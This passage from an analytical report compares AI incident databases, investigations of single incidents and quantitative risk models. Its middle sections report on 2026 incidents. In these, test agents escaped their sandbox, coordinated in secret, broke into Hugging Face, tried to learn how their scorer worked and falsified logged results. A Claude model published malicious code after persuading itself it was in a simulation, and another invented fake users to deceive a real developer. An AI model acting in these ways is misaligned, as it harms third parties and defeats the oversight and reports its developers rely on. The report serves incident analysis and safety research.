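The AI Incident Database publishes the same kind of coding for a smaller set of 988 incidents. AI is the main cause in 699 of them (71 per cent) and humans in 281 (28 per cent). Hadan and colleagues found technical causes in only 12 per cent of the incidents they studied. The two sets of figures come from different samples and also classify causes differently. If a shop's facial recognition system leads to a false accusation, the incident can count as the AI's action under the first scheme and as the shop's failure to take precautions under the second.

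Intentional harm has grown quickly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database (9 per cent). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents classed as intentional has risen every year since 2021, as has the share attributed to humans. "Intentional" is broader than "malicious", so the two sources' figures are not strictly comparable. An older edition of the Tracker attributed 35 per cent of all incidents, and 57 per cent of those from 2025, to malicious actors, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

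This trend is weak evidence that people matter more and models less, because the scheme records frauds as human-caused if a person chose to commit them, even when they depended on a model. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and reports of these have increased sharply since 2022. Fraudsters did not have cheap, convincing fake video before then, so a new model capability probably made many of these frauds possible.

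### Who answers for the harm

Richards and colleagues agreed with critics that press reports contain too little technical detail to teach engineers much, so they used the AI Incident Database to study responsibility instead. They compared incidents by who built the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and whether anyone responded officially.

In the data, clearly identifiable companies were not held to account more often. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer led to few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the strongest demands for action and new laws. Tentative evidence also suggested that harmed organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, for instance a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

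These patterns describe how responsibility works in practice, not who ought to bear it. They are also a reason not to use public responses to measure causes. If a company stays silent after an accident, the record will contain less about the company's role, and a person coding the incident may attribute more of it to the AI system or the user.

### Selection by the press

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities:

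recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

News-based databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or widespread harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the press reports one in 10 deepfake frauds against celebrities and one in 1,000 accidental deletions by business software. A database with 100 such frauds and 10 such deletions would then represent 1,000 real frauds and 10,000 real deletions, so the type of incident with fewer records would actually be ten times as common.

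Changes over time are safer to interpret than totals, but only if the reporting bias stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two ways the bias could change. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect.

Incidents also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024, with one case each, and 12 in 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Some entries described one person, while others summarised a much wider problem. Three of the 12 were reports of safety tests. So a cause that appears in a tenth of incidents could account for almost none of the harm or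 nearly all of it.

### No record of uneventful use

Even a perfect list of accidents would lack the comparison needed to identify what raises the risk. Suppose an investigator finds excessive permissions in 80 per cent of accidents with AI agents. If 80 per cent of all agents have excessive permissions, including those that never cause trouble, agents with them have accidents no more often than agents without. If only 20 per cent of all agents have them, the accident rate with excessive permissions is

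(0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.2 / 0.8) = 16

times the rate without. The database would look the same in both cases.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur, separately from harm. If harm grows faster than exposure, they class the problem as escalating. If exposure grows and harm per use falls, they class it as mitigating, a sign that existing safeguards may be working. When the data cannot support even a rough estimate, they do not classify the problem. This method can show whether use of a technology is becoming more dangerous. Finding out why would require exposure figures for each suspected cause, such as the number of agents with write access, and companies rarely publish these figures.

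### Missing facts, hindsight and disagreement

Most databases also lack the information needed to tell whether a failure came from the model or its surroundings. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators obtain logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Without the logs, someone classifying the incident cannot tell whether the retailer's agent misunderstood the customer or received the wrong account number from another program. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes requiring every record to include details of how the agent failed, since the main databases either make these details optional or have no explicit field for them.

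Hindsight adds a different error, because coders who know the outcome are likely to judge the precautions more harshly than someone who saw only the plans. Once 300 records have disappeared, the missing confirmation step looks like an obvious mistake. Yet the retailer may have left out the same step for dozens of other actions that never caused a problem, and nobody would have called those omissions negligent.

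Coders also disagree, apparently more about causes than about harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, two coders independently classified 150 of the incidents. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

Deciding who deployed a system can also be difficult. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for the system's provider and from 0.66 to 0.84 for its deployer. In one case, the AI Incident Database lists hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as its deployers, alongside Meta, so a count of failures by deployers would include a crime against Meta.

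The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human experts on 10 incidents. On causes, every model agreed with the experts' final joint answer more often than the experts had first agreed with each other. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because it rests on only 10 incidents. On severity, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, so it is an undemanding standard for the models to match. The experts and the models also read the same press reports, so their agreement cannot make up for facts that the reports left out.

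Agreement on causes can be much higher when the categories are narrow. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 failures in services that run AI models for customers. Engineers used a detailed rulebook to sort them into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A check of agreement on 31 failures gave a kappa of 0.89. But all four categories concern running the service, so the study provides little evidence about harmful answers or actions by a model that is working normally.

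### What follows for catastrophic risk

None of these collections contains an AI disaster with more than a million deaths, the kind of outcome that the experts in the Delphi study had to consider. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 fell far short of that. The collections therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of such catastrophes due to each cause, and neither can the 58 per cent figure for organisational causes in privacy and ethics cases.

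The absence of catastrophes is also weak evidence that dangerous capabilities matter little. A model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon will produce no incidents of that kind, however poor its safeguards, and the first model capable of helping may produce one before the databases show any trend. A new capability can quickly change the mix of incidents, as deepfakes did. Successful precautions also prevent incidents that would otherwise appear in the databases.

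Incident data can still show that a weakness exists. Companies have broken the law, released products they knew to be unsafe and given AI agents more access than the agents needed. If a catastrophe would require one of these weaknesses, that weakness is not hypothetical.

Past incidents are more informative about some kinds of catastrophe than others. An agent with too much access could make the same mistake in a hospital or a power grid as on a home computer, with far worse results, so everyday accidents are relevant to that danger. They are much less informative about biological weapons, where the main uncertainty is whether a model can enable someone to succeed who otherwise could not.

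## What investigations of single incidents conclude

*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, covers security breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. It briefly explains that Claude models malfunctioned because of misconfigured test environments and gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's own investigation also found that three models had carried out the breaches, that they reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real, and that live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. Someone deciding whether to change the models or the tests would need those details.

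Investigators can read logs, interview staff and work out the order of decisions. This lets them identify contributing factors, which are conditions that made the harm more likely or more severe, as well as the immediate cause. In the retailer's case, the immediate cause was an overly broad delete command. An investigator with access to the engineers' emails might also learn that somebody had questioned the agent's permissions months earlier.

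### The Uber crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report on the fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers every layer from the software to federal regulation.

The car's automated driving system detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the system relied on the operator to take over. The car hit her at 39 miles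 an hour.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

Uber switched off the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, and did not fully replace them. It had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, and though it could review how operators behaved, it rarely did. There had been earlier warnings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode in the previous 18 months, most of them minor. The NTSB found that Uber had not guarded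 against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests, and the NTSB listed the state transport department's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. It also criticised the lack of federal safety standards.

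The NTSB treated the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian as a risk that Uber should have managed, and did not list it separately in its statement of causes. It reasoned that a system still in development will have limitations, and that how dangerous they are depends on the safeguards around the system. Another investigator could have recorded the same facts as a fault in the software.

Although the operator's conduct was the immediate cause, none of the NTSB's six recommendations concerns the operator personally. Two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil claims for damages, so it can direct its recommendations to whoever is able to prevent future crashes.

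### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Agents running on two of the models escaped the test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

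METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help the group find ways to cheat on the test. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* points to one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

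The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing their surroundings or copying an answer they should not have been able to reach, which reinforced the behaviour. Probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI had also trained that model to be highly persistent.

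The test configuration contributed as well. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 0.22) ÷ (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI could make this comparison because, unlike the compilers of incident databases, it also knew about the tasks that had caused no trouble. The comparison still doesn't prove that the lack of a solution drove the agents to cheat, since the unsolved tasks may have differed in other ways. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange the longer they could work.

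OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions.
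- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

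News coverage of OpenAI's report differed in emphasis. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed signals, while the advisory firm IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focused on monitoring and governance. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

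### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported on 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, had left the connection open.

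The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one organisation in four runs and continued each time after recognising that the system was real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

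Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed these incidents, although the earliest dated from April. The affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it accepted that the distinction isn't sharp. It thought a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It also criticised how far Mythos 5 went, regardless of what the model believed about its surroundings.

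Anthropic's later analysis attributed more of the incident to the model. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports the 9 September findings about the malicious package. The misconfiguration had not changed, but Anthropic had now examined why the model interpreted the evidence as it did. It offered biased reasoning as an explanation for a mistake that had been partly excused in the July account as a false belief.

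The September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### The British test of Mythos 5

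Between 25 and 28 July, the UK institute AISI ran its own hacking test of Mythos 5 and deliberately gave the model internet access. AISI allowed such access as standard at the time but no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (23 October 2026). The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

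Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the worst case. After failing at the intended task, the model wrongly assumed that an unrelated open-source project belonged to its target and tried to add malicious code to it. When the developer in charge refused, the model invented other users to vouch for the code. The developer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out. Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal tests, but found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

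Anthropic then replayed the transcript from chosen points and changed the information given to the model. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the unaltered replays, but in only 13 per cent when researchers added a warning to its notes, before the attack, that real people could be harmed. Once an attack was under way, inserting evidence that the developers were real had much less effect, raising the share of replays in which the model stopped on its own from 2 to 5 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to momentum, meaning that the model came to treat the plan as sound on the basis of its own progress notes.

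Warnings appeared less effective in AISI's separate investigation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model kept attempting attacks after AISI repeatedly told it that its targets were real people with no part in the test. It often acknowledged the possible harm and continued.

### The cases by layer

The table names whoever made each attribution. A dash means that the accounts described above attribute nothing to that layer.

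| | Uber crash | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software or model | Did not recognise a pedestrian (NTSB) | Agents cheated and knowingly went beyond their task (OpenAI, METR) | Models reacted differently to real targets; Mythos 5 was reckless (Anthropic) | Deceived a real person and rarely stopped (Anthropic, AISI) |
| Configuration | Volvo's safety systems off, one operator instead of two (NTSB) | Unsolvable tasks, long runs, safeguards off (OpenAI) | Internet open by mistake, safeguards off (Anthropic) | Internet open on purpose, safeguards off (Anthropic) |
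| Monitoring | Operator distracted, and Uber rarely checked (NTSB) | Staff saw early signals but let testing continue (OpenAI) | Nobody noticed for months (Anthropic) | – |
| Organisation | Inadequate safety culture (NTSB) | Warnings did not reach the right leaders (OpenAI) | Misunderstanding with the testing partner (Anthropic) | – |
| Governance | Weak state oversight, no federal standards (NTSB) | – | – | – |

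### Containment or conduct

Anthropic's tests strongly support the view that surrounding factors matter most. The models went through an open connection, and closing it would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI's evidence also supports this view. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses in its products reduced the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

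That last claim needs some caution because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

The incidents also support the view that the model matters most. The agents at OpenAI found previously unknown weaknesses in the real barriers around them. A less capable model might have stayed inside the same test environment, so the strength of containment needed depends on the model. The agents also knew they were exceeding their task, whereas some of the Claude models might have behaved better with better information.

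Anthropic's replays allow the closest comparison because Anthropic changed the model and its information separately. Three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. Giving Mythos 5 an early warning reduced its rate to 13 per cent. Replacing Mythos 5 and warning it therefore had similar effects, and either would have prevented most of the attacks. So both views can be right about the same incident, as in the earlier arithmetic of shared causes. These results are limited because the replays started from one point in one transcript, and the other models were continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun.

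A sealed test environment contains every model that OpenAI or Anthropic puts in it, including models whose tendencies nobody has studied yet, but it offers no protection once the company gives a model to customers who need it to use the internet. A model's tendency to stop when it recognises a real target remains after release, though the replays suggest that a company can't count on it after an attack has started.

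### The remedies

OpenAI's plan of action lists 34 measures. Fourteen concern the security of its research systems, three monitoring and four its response to incidents. The other 13 change the model's training or add tests of its behaviour. About 62 per cent of the measures therefore address the model's surroundings, although this share does not measure their cost or effect.

One measure directly addresses the decision of 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also defining who has the authority to stop a test. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

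Anthropic's July plan likewise combined more monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies with further training to address the behaviour Mythos 5 had shown.

OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September 2026. This was a deployment decision made in response to a model's propensity. It protects the public from the product but does not limit what the model might do inside the company. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so a decision of this kind would not have prevented the attack.

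### Who investigates

The NTSB had no stake in Uber's reputation, whereas in the 2026 cases the companies that trained the models and ran most of the tests also controlled the evidence. A developer may be more comfortable reporting a faulty connection, which it can close, than a tendency that models it sells might also have. This does not make the companies' findings false. OpenAI published its own staff's mistaken advice, and Anthropic's second assessment was more critical of its model than the first.

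METR's investigation was independent only within limits it negotiated with OpenAI. It covered seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

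The logs were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and outsiders cannot access the records needed to resolve the discrepancy.

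METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and examine training data. It had already documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reader of METR's report on LessWrong asked for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, guaranteed by law if necessary.

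Anthropic has since gone some way towards this. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that the team's six members may publish their assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The arrangement is voluntary, whereas the NTSB's powers come from Congress.

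### Where an investigation stops

Every cause has its own causes, so an investigator needs a stopping rule for how far back to go. The rule is often unstated, and it can determine which layer gets the blame.

In the Hugging Face case, an investigator who stops at the agents' decision to attack will find fault with the model. Asking why the agents wanted to cheat leads to the unsolved tasks and to rewards in training. Asking why the tests were still running leads to the advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI's report leaves the question of why experienced staff thought it safe to continue to a separate review of the company's processes, and it doesn't discuss whether deadlines or competition played a part. The governance cells for the 2026 cases are empty because the published accounts don't extend to governance, so they are not evidence that governance played no part.

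METR's agreement with OpenAI partly determined where its investigation stopped. Training and incident response were out of scope, so the report had to focus mainly on what the agents thought and did.

The NTSB traced the causes further back but still had to choose a probable cause. Visual Expert criticised it for naming the operator after finding so many failings at Uber. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, gave the company more prominence than the formal wording did, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). The NTSB's list of causes ends at Uber's inadequate safety culture and does not include what made it inadequate.

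The list of probable and contributing causes also omits the design of the central strip near the crash. The strip had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

A handful of cases cannot show how often each layer fails. The AI incidents of 2026 described here all came from hacking tests in which developers had switched off safeguards and told the models to attack something. The rates vary widely even among these tests. Anthropic's first search found 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's test produced 9 in 43, or about 1 in 5. Many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working internet connection, so the first figure is a poor measure of what Claude would do with internet access. The retailer could not use either figure to estimate how often its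 support agent will exceed its instructions.

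## Risk models that put both kinds of factor in one calculation

An analyst without an accident rate can still estimate a risk by breaking the path to harm into steps and estimating each one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply three quantities: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to end in harm, and how severe that harm is. The paper comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that graded developers' safety frameworks.

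The earlier calculation of the retailer's lost records was a small risk model that combined the AI model's error rate, the permissions and the backups. Model properties and surrounding factors fit into one calculation because each changes the probability of some step or the harm at the end. If a more capable AI model makes one step easier and a better defence makes another harder, multiplying the probabilities and the harm gives the net effect.

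Writing down the steps also shows where help from AI would matter most. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points to bottlenecks, which are steps that attackers rarely complete without AI. Raising the chance of completing such a step from 5 to 10 per cent doubles the risk, while raising the chance of completing an easy step from 90 to 95 per cent increases the risk by less than 6 per cent.

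### Four methods

In Murray and colleagues' scenario-based estimation method, analysts choose an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each number in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every number from these ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible results.

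A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. It is useful when failures share a cause. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 per cent of the time. But suppose one company in ten has an understaffed security team, and each safeguard fails 55 per cent of the time there and 5 per cent elsewhere. Each still fails 10 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that both fail is

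0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

A network that includes staffing as a cause captures the difference. Jackson and colleagues describe a network, which some of them proposed earlier in 2026, that includes both defences and AI capabilities. It estimates whether a cyber threat that uses AI crosses a threshold for action, such as pausing a deployment. Such networks grow quickly, since an effect with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

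Probabilistic risk assessment comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers can usually list in advance how a machine might fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted it for systems whose failures are harder to list. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to harm and backward from harm to the features. Murray and colleagues report the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

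P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The first term is a model property, and the other two depend largely on the model's surroundings. Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1 gives a probability of about 1 in 1,100. If the chance of misuse, set here at 0.01, could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.03, the probability ranges from about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 370. The framework therefore gives broad ranges instead of exact figures.

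In STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, analysts draw the control structure and ask how each control action could lead to a loss, but they don't estimate probabilities. If an employee at the retailer has to approve deletions, the approval might be wrong, or it might come after the agent has acted. The analysts then look for reasons, such as a screen that shows the customer's name but not the number of records affected. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to AI control, which aims to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is misaligned. STPA can include managers and institutions as easily as software, as *From Silos to Systems* recommends, so it can identify organisational causes that the other methods might then quantify.

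| Method | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based estimation | A detailed scenario, past data, test scores and expert estimates | A range of yearly harm, for example in dollars |
| Bayesian network | Causes, effects and the probabilities that link them | The probability of crossing a threshold |
| Framework of Wisakanto and colleagues | A systematic list of the system's features, with reasoned ratings | Bands of risk and a report card |
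| STPA | Losses to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls each part | Ways in which control could fail |

### A ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used scenario-based estimation for nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a program that is open to the internet, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. The baseline, in which AI gives attackers no significant help, is

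10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4 per cent is the product of nine steps, from getting in to encrypting the files. The number of gangs also comes from a chain of estimates. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals that use other people's ransomware, and assumed that 200 of them are ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40 per cent of these gangs attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten.

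A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how much the result changes. Murray and colleagues give 5th and 95th percentile estimates for each input. The table varies one input at a time between those estimates and keeps the others at their most likely values. Murray and colleagues did not publish this analysis, but it is a simple calculation from their figures.

| Input | Kind of factor | Most likely value (range) | Yearly harm across the range |
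|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Surrounding: attackers | 10 (1–40) | $10m–$410m |
| Attempts per gang | Surrounding: attackers | 200 (75–500) | $38m–$256m |
| Recovery cost per attack | Surrounding: victims | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5m) | $58m–$209m |
| Running malicious code | Surrounding: attackers and defences | 50% (20–90%) | $41m–$184m |
| Getting in | Surrounding: attackers and defences | 60% (25–90%) | $43m–$154m |
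| Gaining administrator rights | Surrounding: attackers and defences | 70% (25–90%) | $37m–$132m |
| Average ransom per attack, including unpaid ones | Surrounding: attackers and victims | $165,000 ($50,000–$400,000) | $88m–$132m |
| Spreading through the network | Surrounding: attackers and defences | 65% (50–80%) | $79m–$126m |
| Encrypting the files | Surrounding: attackers and defences | 80% (60–90%) | $77m–$115m |
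| Each of four easier steps | Surrounding: attackers and defences | 85–90% | At most $84m–$114m |
| Hacking tasks the AI model can solve | Model property: capability | Not in the baseline | Changes most of the values above |

The number of gangs changes the result most because it is the least certain input, which does not make it the best target for reducing harm. The model multiplies its inputs, so cutting any of them except the two costs by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth. The two costs are added together, so cutting the average ransom by a tenth cuts the total by only 2 per cent. Policymakers need to know how far each input can be changed and at what cost, which the ranges do not measure.

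Murray and colleagues ran a fuller analysis that varied everything at once and treated all the steps as a single probability of success. Across the nine scenarios, they found that the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

### How AI capability enters the result

The capability measure comes from two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. For the ransomware scenario, nine human experts estimated what attackers could do with AI models able to solve progressively harder tasks. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five imaginary experts and make the same kind of estimates for all nine scenarios.

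With AI from October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of the attackers' chance of running malicious code were most concentrated around 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the baseline. That change alone would add about $23 million a year to the harm. The companies could offset it by isolating their backups enough to reduce the attackers' chance of spreading through the network from 65 to 53 per cent. Neither a test of the AI model nor an audit of the companies' backups could show that one change offsets the other.

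In seven of the nine scenarios, AI from late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues used the Shapley method to divide each change in risk among the four main factors, with logarithms so that the order in which the factors change doesn't matter. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and increased their success rate by half, the risk would triple. The method would attribute log 2 / log 3, or 63 per cent, of the increase to the first change and 37 per cent to the second. No factor contributed the most in all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute the most in any of them.

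These shares describe how AI helps attackers, but they do not divide the risk between the AI model and its surroundings. The calculation holds defences constant and assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so the whole increase counts as the AI's effect.

Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI developer's safeguards. Suppose full access would double the yearly harm from $102 million to $204 million, and safeguards prevented 90 per cent of that increase. The total would then be

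102 + 0.1 × 102 ≈ $112 million

Total harm would be 45 per cent lower than with full access, but the harm added by AI would be 90 per cent lower. The second figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

### Organisational factors and shared causes

The ransomware model has no input for the AI developer's staffing, release decisions or response to warnings. An analyst could add the probability that staff fail to act on an alert, but would have little evidence for estimating it. OpenAI's decision of 27 June 2026 to let its test continue is a single case, and one failure in one decision gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.5 to 100 per cent for the failure rate.

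Leaving the factor out is still a guess about its value. In the ransomware model, leaving out safeguards amounts to assuming that they never work. In a model of accidents at the retailer, leaving out the chance that staff ignore alerts would amount to assuming that they always respond. Omissions can therefore make a risk look larger or smaller than it is.

These calculations are also difficult because their inputs can share causes. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The 13 inputs in the ransomware baseline form 78 pairs, and any pair could be related. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attack has succeeded so far. The experts then have to remember that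 a company whose first defences failed is more likely to have a poor security team, and adjust their later estimates accordingly.

### Missing data and expert judgement

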